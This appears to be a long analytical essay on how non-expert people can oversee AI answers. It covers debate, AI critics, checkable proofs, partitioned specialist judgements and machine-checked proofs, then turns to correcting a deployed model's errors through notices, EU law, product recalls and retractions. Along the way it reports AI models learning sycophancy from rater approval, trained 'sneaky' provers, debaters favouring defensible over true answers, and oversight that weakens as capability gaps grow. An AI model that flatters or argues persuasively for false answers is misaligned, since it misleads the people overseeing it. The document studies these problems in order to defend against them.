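Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments because many of an expert's claims are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. A layperson can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject.

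Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only if the people who agree could have noticed a mistake. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's word. Suppose an AI is right nine times out of ten, and a student endorses 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. The student's endorsement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 90 to about 93 per cent. If the student endorsed 80 per cent of both, the endorsement would leave the probability at 90 per cent.

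An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI has no financial interest of its own, but a model trained on raters' approval may have learned to give answers that please them. A model's exam and benchmark scores are roughly equivalent to credentials, and show how good it is in general but not whether a particular answer is right.

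Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because some claims that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there then will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge. For an AI, the equivalent is its record on questions whose answers someone can establish.

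In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that such evidence helps people who don't already trust the right sources. A well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than an expert who lacks debating skill. People need to know a field to tell whether its experts agree too readily, because scientists have to rely on one another's work. In Levy's view, people use Goldman's criteria to extend their trust from old sources to new ones. A student who learned statistics from a mistaken AI could therefore apply the criteria carefully and end up trusting whoever repeats the mistake.

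The objection is weaker when developers can design how the evidence is produced. They can have two AI systems argue opposite sides, or they can question specialists separately, so that the judge doesn't have to work out who influenced whom. But somebody still has to show that the design works, which requires testing it on questions with known answers.

Goldman's layperson also differs from many novice overseers in having no opinion on the subject, or none they feel entitled to rely on. A student who wrongly but confidently believes that p = 0.03 means a 3 per cent chance that the null hypothesis is true doesn't feel like a layperson on that point, and will judge the experts by whether they share this belief.

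The main methods ask different things of the judge:

| Method | Kind of evidence | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AI systems | Arguments | Enough to tell a sound rebuttal from a fluent one |
| Critique by an AI | Arguments | Whether the flaw it points out is real |
| Answers trained to be checkable | Arguments | How to follow each step |
| A vote among several judges | Agreement | Enough for some of them to notice what others miss |
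| Specialists who each rule out answers in their own field | Track record | Which answers in that one field are wrong |
| Proof checked by a program | Arguments | What the proved statement means |

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so an AI debater would do best by telling the truth. The judge would then only need to follow the exchange rather than find the flaws alone.

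Early experiments with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Debate did better when researchers gave the debaters the story and hid it from the judge. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people judging such debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. Those judges could understand the story but hadn't seen it, so once a debater quoted the relevant passage, they could check whether it supported the claim. A quotation from a statistics textbook is less help to a judge who doesn't understand it. When another group tested AI judges in 2024 on questions with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

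Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well debate would work as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. They modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games. With a gap of that size, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time with debate and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three other games, one of which involved code with hidden backdoors. The rates fell further for stronger systems. All the overseers were AI models, so the figures are little evidence of how people would do, but they give no reason to think that debate works however large the gap.

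Newer experiments have tested people who start out with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior views judged claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* addresses misconceptions more directly. Participants chose between two statements on one of ten little-known scientific or technical topics, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic as a whole, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, whereas a single AI adviser assigned to one side left it at about 50 per cent.

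That is a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 was right about 85 per cent of the time when it answered similar questions for the same project without any debate. People would probably have scored far higher by copying a good model than by judging the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, although that drop could have been due to chance.

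The researchers also asked some participants about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for instance, might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result therefore doesn't show whether debate corrects the belief behind an error, such as a student's misconception about p-values, or only the error itself.

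Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. But when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong and outnumbered adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels, which supports choosing reviewers who learned the subject from different sources.

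Skilful presentation can also sway a verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which devices such as jargon and extra length moved judgements by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Novices may be especially easy to sway this way, because judges who lack the knowledge to test an argument have little but its presentation to go on.

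Some true answers are also hard to argue for. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that might be very good at predicting the next word of a technical document but unable to explain its prediction, because the prediction rests on thousands of small statistical patterns. A debater rewarded for winning would do better to pick a word that is easier to defend. They expect this problem wherever pattern recognition works better than explicit reasoning.

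A judge who sees only a written argument for each answer, with no exchange between the debaters, has even more to do, because they have to find the weak points alone. Presenting arguments this way made no detectable difference in the experiment with GPT-3.5 described earlier.

### Critique, and right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge may recognise a flaw they would never have noticed alone once an AI critic points it out, much as the Auckland students could repair a bug after a failed test. William Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who saw an AI's critiques of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. The statistics learners caught about 15 per cent of a chatbot's errors, and would catch about 22 per cent if critiques helped them as much.

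But people can check a summary against its source text. On harder material, the judge has to know whether the critic is right. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets for studying this, made up of worked solutions and arguments in which experts have marked the errors. They cover 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, 319 medical questions, 191 graduate-level science questions, 648 programming problems, and 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, which experts reviewed sentence by sentence. For the graduate-level science questions, experts edited most of the flawed solutions to make them more likely to deceive a non-expert with time to search the web.

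Recchia and colleagues asked AI models to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where. On the science questions, GPT-4o flagged 75 per cent of the flawed solutions, but it named the experts' recorded error in only 41 per cent of them. It also flagged 34 per cent of the correct solutions.

Suppose a critic with those rates reviewed 1,000 answers, of which 100 were wrong. It would object to 75 of the wrong answers and about 307 of the right ones. Only 41 of its 382 objections, or about one in nine, would identify a real error. An expert could sort through them, but a novice who trusted the critic would reject hundreds of correct answers, and one who found it unreliable would soon ignore it. Current models are much better critics than GPT-4o was in 2024. The same calculation applies to them with lower error rates, although the errors they miss may be harder for a person to see.

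Most research on oversight methods measures only whether the judge's verdict was right. Suppose an AI states that p = 0.03 means a 3 per cent chance that the drug does nothing, and a student rejects this because they think the figure should always be 5 per cent, the usual threshold for significance. The verdict is correct, but the student will approve the answer if the AI changes the 3 to a 5. If a developer trains on that verdict, the model may learn to make the error in the form the student accepts. With only two possible verdicts, a judge who understands nothing will also be right half the time by guessing.

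Experts also have trouble identifying flaws in reasoning. In the programming set, experts read arguments about whether a program worked. When an argument reached the wrong conclusion, the expert's account of what was wrong with it matched the recorded flaw 60 per cent of the time. When it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, the figure was 26 per cent. Some of the mismatches may come from arguments with several flaws, where two experts could reasonably name different ones. People may also read less critically once they agree with the conclusion. Asking judges to name the error, and marking their reasons as well as their verdicts, would expose this, but it takes more work because an expert has to write the answer key.

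### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Developers can also train the AI to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. In a 2024 experiment by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, which *FindTheFlaws* summarises, a strong model (the "prover") wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and a weaker model (the "verifier") judged them. Training rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions and a "sneaky" one for incorrect solutions, while the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

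In a good system of this kind, a prover can convince the verifier of a correct answer but not of an incorrect one. The sneaky prover tests the second requirement because it keeps producing errors that the verifier hasn't yet learned to catch. Compared with training for correctness alone, this training made explanations more legible, meaning that people and smaller models could judge them more accurately, but it made the answers modestly less accurate.

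This gives the judge several easier questions in place of one hard one. A person who can't solve a long problem may still be able to confirm that 24 + 100 = 124 and that 24 is about 19 per cent of 124. The method works only if the judge can assess every step. Most adults can follow the steps of school arithmetic, but the definition of a p-value can't be broken into steps like these. An AI could calculate p = 0.03 correctly and then add a false sentence about what that value means, and a novice who had checked every line of the calculation might trust that sentence more as a result.

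### Specialists who only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody can judge an entire answer, but several people can each judge part of it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

Suppose every patient in a set of cases has chest pain with one of four causes, which are the heart, the lungs, the digestive system and anxiety. For each case, the researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the cause lies in that specialist's field. If the answer is yes, they have the true diagnosis. If it is no, they have ruled out one of the three wrong diagnoses, and each of the three was equally likely to be ruled out because they picked the specialist at random.

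Suppose specialists have ruled out one cause in each of 1,000 cases, and the AI chose the ruled-out cause in 100 of them. A wrong diagnosis has only a one-in-three chance of matching the ruled-out cause, so the AI probably made about 300 wrong diagnoses in all. Its accuracy is therefore about 70 per cent, although nobody has established the true cause in any of the cases.

In general, if there are *K* possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases,

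accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The method needs more judgements, because ruling out one answer gives less information than knowing the right one. At 70 per cent accuracy with four options, researchers need nearly four times as many cases for an equally precise estimate. The number rises with more options, and estimates varied widely on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries. Yin and colleagues got the most stable results by combining many ruled-out answers with a few known ones. They also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better AI systems, and the systems it found outperformed hand-designed ones.

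The experiments generated the specialists' judgements from answer keys, so they don't show how well the method works when specialists make mistakes. The formula magnifies small errors. If specialists wrongly rule out the true cause in 5 per cent of the cases, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's, *q* falls from 0.90 to 0.87 and the estimated accuracy falls from 70 to 61 per cent.

Errors that the specialists share with the AI would be worse, because they would hide its mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and in five of the other 30 the specialist has the same misconception as the AI and rules out the true cause. The AI avoids the ruled-out answer in all 70 cases it got right, in about two-thirds of the 25 ordinary errors, and in all five shared errors, which makes about 91.7 cases. The formula then gives an accuracy of 75 per cent instead of the true 70, because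 it counts the five shared errors as correct answers. Specialists who learned their field from the AI would therefore make it look more accurate than it is.

The method also needs a list of possible answers, each belonging to somebody's field. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions can take this form, as when engineers responsible for different parts of a product each confirm that a bug didn't start in theirs. An explanation of a p-value is harder to divide this way. But the general idea is still useful for novices, who can contribute by judging only what they know well, provided that someone else covers the rest.

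### Proofs that a program checks

A machine-checked proof requires the least of the judge. In the programming language Lean, a program checks that each step of a proof follows fixed rules. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line a second without sleep would need about 197 days to read it.

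People can know that the proof is right without reading its 17 million lines, but someone has to understand the statement it proves. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of one half, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. If a formal version of that statement defined the function or its zeros wrongly, the program could certify a correct proof of something else. The statement is short and many mathematicians know what it should be, so in this case experts could check it quickly.

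A novice may misunderstand what a formally verified theorem means, even when the theorem is simple. For example, a program could verify a proof that if a drug does nothing, a valid test will give a p-value of 0.03 or lower at most 3 per cent of the time. A student with the usual misconception could accept this true theorem and take it to mean that a drug with p = 0.03 has a 3 per cent chance of doing nothing. The program only checks the reasoning in the proof, so it can't correct the student's misunderstanding.

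### Changing how people work with the AI

Other measures leave the AI's answer unchanged and try to make the person better at judging it. One is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI shown either before or after they gave their own view. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it first.

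Having people judge before they see the AI's answer takes time on every question, including the many that the AI gets right. People with misconceptions may also defend their wrong first answers. But it creates a record that is useful for oversight. When the first answer differs from the AI's, someone can look more closely, and if the person later holds a false belief, the record can help show whether they held it before they saw the AI's answer.

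Warnings are cheaper. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments with the invented disease from their earlier work, in which an AI labelled one type of tissue sample wrongly every time. In the first, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 per cent were correct. In the second and third, some read a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Participants misclassified the following shares of the samples that the AI got wrong:

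| Experiment and group | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told that 80% of advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

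In the first experiment, the only clear difference was between people told about the 20 per cent and people told nothing, and it appeared only in the later part of the assisted phase. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made little difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made eight times as many errors in that phase as people who never had the AI.

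In the third experiment, once the AI was off, the unwarned group still differed detectably from people who had worked alone, but the warned group no longer did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the copying of errors. It probably did, given the second experiment, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in the third could have been due to chance. In the first two experiments, warnings also had no detectable effect on how people classified evenly balanced samples, where the AI's bias could spread to new cases.

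The warnings had little downside in the first experiment, where they did not lead people to make more mistakes on samples that the AI had labelled correctly. But people did this task almost perfectly alone, so anyone who took the warning seriously could rely on what they saw. A beginner in statistics may have nothing reliable to fall back on. This lack may be why warnings did not weaken the misleading article's influence in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, and why the Tokyo pupils responded to theirs by asking the tutor for more hints.

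Changes to the answers had more specific effects. The shorter answers in Li and colleagues' later experiment probably made logical errors easier to spot because there was less text to follow, but a short answer may also leave out the explanation that a learner needs. Constant uncertainty had mixed effects on learning, which is not surprising, because if an AI hedges everything, learners have as much reason to doubt its true statements as its false ones.

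An AI's stated uncertainty would be more useful if it varied from answer to answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If six of the ten errors are among those 20, a student can find them by looking up only the marked answers. Looking up 20 answers at random would find two errors on average. The student can use the marks without knowing any statistics. However, the marks help only if the AI marks wrong answers as doubtful more often than right ones, and it may confidently state misconceptions it learned from its training data or its raters.

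Teaching the basics first is the most direct remedy, because it gives people some knowledge of their own to check the AI's answers against. In the studies of misinformation, accurate information given in advance was the most consistent protection. However, students who spent five minutes with a sheet of diseases were more overconfident than students who were taught nothing, while those who kept the sheet were the least overconfident. A brief lesson may therefore do more good if people keep the reference and have to consult it for some randomly chosen answers. The teaching also has to come from a source that doesn't share the AI's errors, so a course written by the same AI would be a poor choice.

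### How to test a method

Many of these experiments measured only whether people's answers were right. Tests of an oversight method for novices should also have to show that it helps them find errors, for the right reasons, without teaching them new false beliefs. A suitable experiment could use Lojban, because few people know any, experts have already marked the errors in AI-written arguments about it, and a false belief about its grammar harms nobody.

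The researchers would first test what participants believe. They would then teach everyone a little Lojban, but the lesson for a randomly chosen half would contain one false rule. This would produce some judges with gaps in their knowledge and others with a misconception. Most oversight studies don't separate these groups, though a method could easily help the first and fail the second.

Each participant would then review 200 AI answers, 20 of which contain planted errors. Some of these errors should follow from the false rule, and others should be mistakes that AI models have made unprompted, since errors that researchers invent may be easier to notice. Participants would mark each answer right or wrong and explain any error they found. One group would use the method under test, one would review without help, and a third would accept every answer.

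That third group needs no actual people, because its score is known in advance. Accepting every answer gives 90 per cent accuracy and catches no errors. Suppose people using the new method catch eight of the 20 errors and wrongly reject nine of the 180 correct answers. They have judged 179 answers correctly, or 89.5 per cent, which is slightly less accurate than accepting everything, even though they caught 40 per cent of the errors. Researchers should therefore report the share of errors caught, the share of correct answers rejected, how often the stated reason was right, and how long each review took.

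If each person judged only one planted error, the experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 per cent in the share of errors caught. Having each person judge 20 errors would reduce that number, but less than twentyfold, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

A month later, participants would take a test without the AI. It would cover the planted errors in new sentences, so that participants had to apply the rule and not just recall the wording they had seen. Researchers would compare their results with those of people who had reviewed only correct answers. This test is especially important for debate, because a debate shows the judge a case for a false answer on every question, whereas an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time shows its users a false answer on one question in 50. Even judges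 who choose the right side may remember some of the losing arguments and come to believe them.

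## Correcting a deployed model's mistakes

Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has been giving students a false definition of a p-value. The developer can repair the model and correct the people who have already learned the definition. It can also try to correct copies of the error in lecture notes, reports, computer code and other AI models.

Developers usually correct a model by training it further, changing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), or going back to an earlier version. These fixes change what the model writes from then on, but not what a student learned from it last term. If the student wrote a program that mistakenly labels every p-value "probability that the drug does nothing", the program will keep doing so, and colleagues who have never used the chatbot may learn the error from its output.

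Old copies of a mistake can also reach the repaired model. A student might paste last term's notes into a new conversation and ask for a summary. The model may point out the mistake or repeat it in the summary.

### How many people stay misinformed

Suppose that a million people receive the false definition before the developer repairs the model, and that 15 per cent of them spot the error, as in the statistics lesson. The developer then publishes a notice. Of the people who missed the error, 30 per cent read the notice, and 70 per cent of those readers correct their belief.

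| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Received the false definition | 1,000,000 |
| Did not notice the error | 850,000 |
| Did not notice it, but read the later notice | 255,000 |
| Gave up the false belief after reading | 178,500 |
| Still misinformed | 671,500 |

If *d* is the share who notice, *r* the share of the rest who read the notice and *w* the share of readers for whom it works, the last figure is

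still misinformed = 1,000,000 × (1 − d) × (1 − r × w)

Only the 15 per cent comes from an experiment, and the other two percentages are assumptions. The calculation also counts everyone who missed the error as believing it, which is too pessimistic because some will have ignored or forgotten the answer. But it assumes that every successful correction is permanent, and if half of the corrected people later went back to the old belief, about 761,000 would be misinformed.

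Changing one assumption at a time shows where the losses occur:

| Change | Still misinformed |
|---|---|
| The notice works for everyone who reads it | 595,000 |
| Twice as many people notice the error themselves | 553,000 |
| Twice as many people read the notice | 493,000 |
| Everyone reads the notice | 255,000 |
| The developer repairs the model after 100,000 people, not a million | 67,150 |

A better-written notice helps least, because most people never see it. Each extra percentage point of people who notice the error themselves lowers the total by 7,900, more than an extra point at either of the other steps. But a developer can't make people notice an error in an answer they read months ago, so once the false answers are out, it can do most by getting more people to read the correction.

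Repairing the model early does more than any of these, because it stops the false definition from reaching more people. About 150 of the first 1,000 people to receive it would notice something wrong. If any of them reported it, the developer could act, provided it could distinguish their reports from those of people who had mistaken a right answer for a wrong one.

### What developers do now

The best-documented withdrawal of a faulty model is OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version,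 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's provisional explanation fits the worry about training an AI on the judgements of the people it advises. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

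OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. In a second statement, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises all concern the model and future versions of it. OpenAI did not mention contacting people who had used the faulty version in either statement, or advise them to recheck what it had told them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, though OpenAI did not say how many of them had received sycophantic answers.

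Sycophancy would have been hard to correct person by person. One explanation can serve everyone who received the same false definition, but sycophantic answers vary with what each user has said. One user may have needed a correction about p-values, while another needed to hear that their business plan was poor. Still, a short message in the affected conversations, saying that the model had been too ready to agree, would have shown people which answers to doubt.

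No provider of a general-purpose chatbot appears to have said publicly, in 2025 or since, that it traced the people who received a particular false answer and told them what was wrong with it. Companies may have done this privately for business customers. They can also reach individual users. In March 2023, after a bug may have exposed the payment details of some ChatGPT subscribers, OpenAI identified those subscribers and wrote to them. Finding everyone who received a false explanation is harder because the wording differs between conversations.

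### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties to correct, monitor and inform, mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as grading students, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because students ask it about statistics.

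| Article | What the provider of a high-risk system must do | Whom it must inform |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply with the Act | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative; also authorities if the system presents a risk |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Nobody directly |
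| 73 | Report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action | Authorities |

The European Commission's *Article 20* currently requires providers to take corrective action immediately once they have reason to think a system does not comply. One false answer would not necessarily show noncompliance, since the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not perfection.

Deployers are the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, but the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the law, excludes anyone using the system for a personal, non-professional activity. The provider would therefore tell a hospital about a faulty diagnostic tool, and the hospital could tell its staff. A student using a system at home has no right under Article 20 to be told about a fault.

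The reporting duty in Article 73 covers serious harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A false belief about p-values is much less serious and would not have to be reported unless it led to harm of this kind.

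The EU postponed part of the Act in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 20 and the human oversight requirement in Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover Articles 72 and 73. *European Union*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in a large group of regulated products.

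However, the rules the EU postponed include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The duties to monitor and report therefore probably do not bind many providers yet. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

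Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. These reports go to regulators, and none of these articles requires a provider to tell a member of the public that an answer they received was wrong.

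### What happens in product recalls

Manufacturers have long had to reach people who already own a faulty product, and recalls work much better when they can contact those people directly. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that recalls led to a refund, repair or replacement for about 65 per cent of products overall. Most of those were still with manufacturers and shops. For products already in consumers' hands, the figure was 6 per cent, but it was about half when companies could contact buyers directly.

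In the example of the million students, the notice corrected 21 per cent of the people who had missed the error (30 per cent of 70 per cent). If the success rate were 6 per cent, 799,000 would stay misinformed, and if it were 50 per cent, 425,000 would. The comparison is rough because returning a heater takes more effort than reading a message, and many owners of cheap products throw them away, which solves the problem but isn't counted in the figures. But a person who returns a heater no longer has it, whereas a person who reads a correction may still reason from the old belief.

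Medical devices show what it takes to reach nearly everyone. In the United States, makers of certain implants and life-supporting devices must track them after sale. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks about an implant, the manufacturer has ten working days to say who has it and where they live. The FDA also ranks recalls in three classes by how dangerous the fault is, and companies plan their checks to match. These range from contacting nobody to contacting every customer they notified to confirm that the message arrived and that the customer acted on it.

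Without such records, even a recall for a serious defect can fail to reach people. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, many of them for sleep apnoea, because foam inside could break down and users might inhale it. Nine months later, the FDA ordered the company to notify people again because it had concluded that many users still did not know about the recall.

Chatbot providers can in some ways reach their users more easily than heater manufacturers can. Many users have accounts, and the provider can show a message in the same window where the error appeared. An AI company that relied on a blog post would lose the direct contact with users that makes direct recalls work.

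### Copies that outlive the correction

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and marks the paper as unreliable, but other researchers often go on citing it as if it were still valid. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction.

Schneider and other colleagues also traced citations of a single paper, a clinical trial of omega-3 fatty acids in lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of 112 later citations whose text they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. In papers that cited those papers, the researchers found 23 places where false information from the trial might have spread. Readers of these papers may never have seen the original, so a notice attached to it would not help them.

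Citing a retracted paper doesn't prove that an author believes its findings, since some authors cite it for its method and others finished their article before the retraction. But the figures show that a public notice often fails to reach even professional readers with a duty to check their sources. Since 2019, Zotero, a program that researchers use to store references, has checked users' collections against a database of retractions and warned them directly about any retracted papers it finds.

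Errors from an AI are harder to trace than errors from a retracted paper, which other papers cite by title. A student who puts a chatbot's mistaken definition into their own words leaves no citation or original wording to search for. Other AI models may then process the student's version.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this last step. Four AI models wrote short articles about 12 facts, such as where NASA held a particular briefing. Their source material included a false version of each fact, and false accounts outnumbered correct ones three to one. After two rounds of writing, Liu split each simulation into two branches. One added the models' latest articles to the material for the next round, and the other added more outside accounts instead.

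In the final round, 92 of the 96 articles in the branch with recycled articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other branch, a difference of 7.3 percentage points. But only 14 articles in the recycled branch endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the other, which is 8.3 points lower. The models tended to attribute the false claim to other people, which sounds more careful but still gives the next writer all the details.

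The differences are small, and six of the seven additional articles containing the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. False claims were also very common in both branches because the models kept receiving them from outside. The experiment shows how errors can return to models in the text they read, but Liu did not retrain the models, so it does not show how errors might enter a later model through training.

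Liu's second experiment is closer to an attempt at repair. Liu edited the false detail out of earlier articles where possible, then had two models write new ones. In the first run, when Liu left the detail in, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it. When Liu removed the detail, 36 of 48 did. In the second run, both figures were 36. One model wrote that most posts placed the NASA briefing in Houston, although Liu had removed the city's name from the earlier article. The model could still find the name in the outside accounts.

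Fewer than half of the earlier articles were suitable for editing, which may have hidden part of any effect. Even so, the result is what one would expect when an error exists in many places. A developer that corrects or even deletes its own model's answers removes only one source from which other models can pick up the error.

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that models will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject.

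### Objections to telling users

To identify and notify the people who received a false answer, a provider has to store and search users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers. The longer a company keeps these records, the more it can lose in a breach or have to produce in court. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted. A notice can also reveal private information, for instance if it concerns an HIV drug and appears on a shared screen.

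This is a strong objection to keeping conversations longer to correct them. It is weaker where users have chosen to keep their history and the provider already stores it. The search could also run on the user's device. The provider would send out a description of the error, and the app would look for it in saved conversations and show a message if it found a match, without reporting the result. Some COVID-19 contact-tracing apps worked similarly, with phones comparing lists of codes locally. People who delete their conversations would have to rely on public notices.

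Another objection is that users would get too many notices. Someone who asks an AI ten questions a day gets 3,650 answers a year. If 98 per cent are right, 73 are wrong, and few people would read 73 corrections. Doctors already have this problem with prescription-warning software. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. But if providers sent notices for only one error in 50, the AI user would get one or two a year.

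Notices might also make people trust an AI less than its accuracy warrants. Suppose an AI is right 98 per cent of the time, a student working alone is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student has been following the AI on everything. If a notice leads the student to ignore the AI on one question in ten, their accuracy falls to 94.2 per cent, a loss of 3.8 points. The misconception that the notice corrected could have lowered their accuracy by at most 2 points, so the correction could do more harm to accuracy than the error did.

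That depends on the student replacing the AI's answers with guesses. A student who instead looked up one answer in ten in a textbook would lose little and might find other errors. A notice about one definition also gives people less reason to doubt everything else than a general warning does. In the experiment on trickle-down economics, general warnings lowered trust in AI without clearly protecting anyone. If users trust an AI only because they never hear about its mistakes, their trust is unwarranted.

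Companies have a commercial reason not to tell users about their models' mistakes. A provider that does will look less reliable than a competitor that makes the same mistakes and says nothing, and it may also give evidence to people who want to sue. This is an argument for applying the same rule to every provider.

### What a correction service would need

A correction service would first need a record of who was told what. To make one, the provider would have to keep the conversations and find the false answers among correct ones on the same subject. Suppose 50 million conversations mention p-values and one million of them contain the false definition. A search that finds 90 per cent of the false answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other conversations would flag 900,000 conversations correctly and 980,000 wrongly. More than half of the notices would go to people who had been told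 the truth. A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations would reduce the number of mistaken notices, and each notice could quote the user's conversation so that they can see whether it applies to them.

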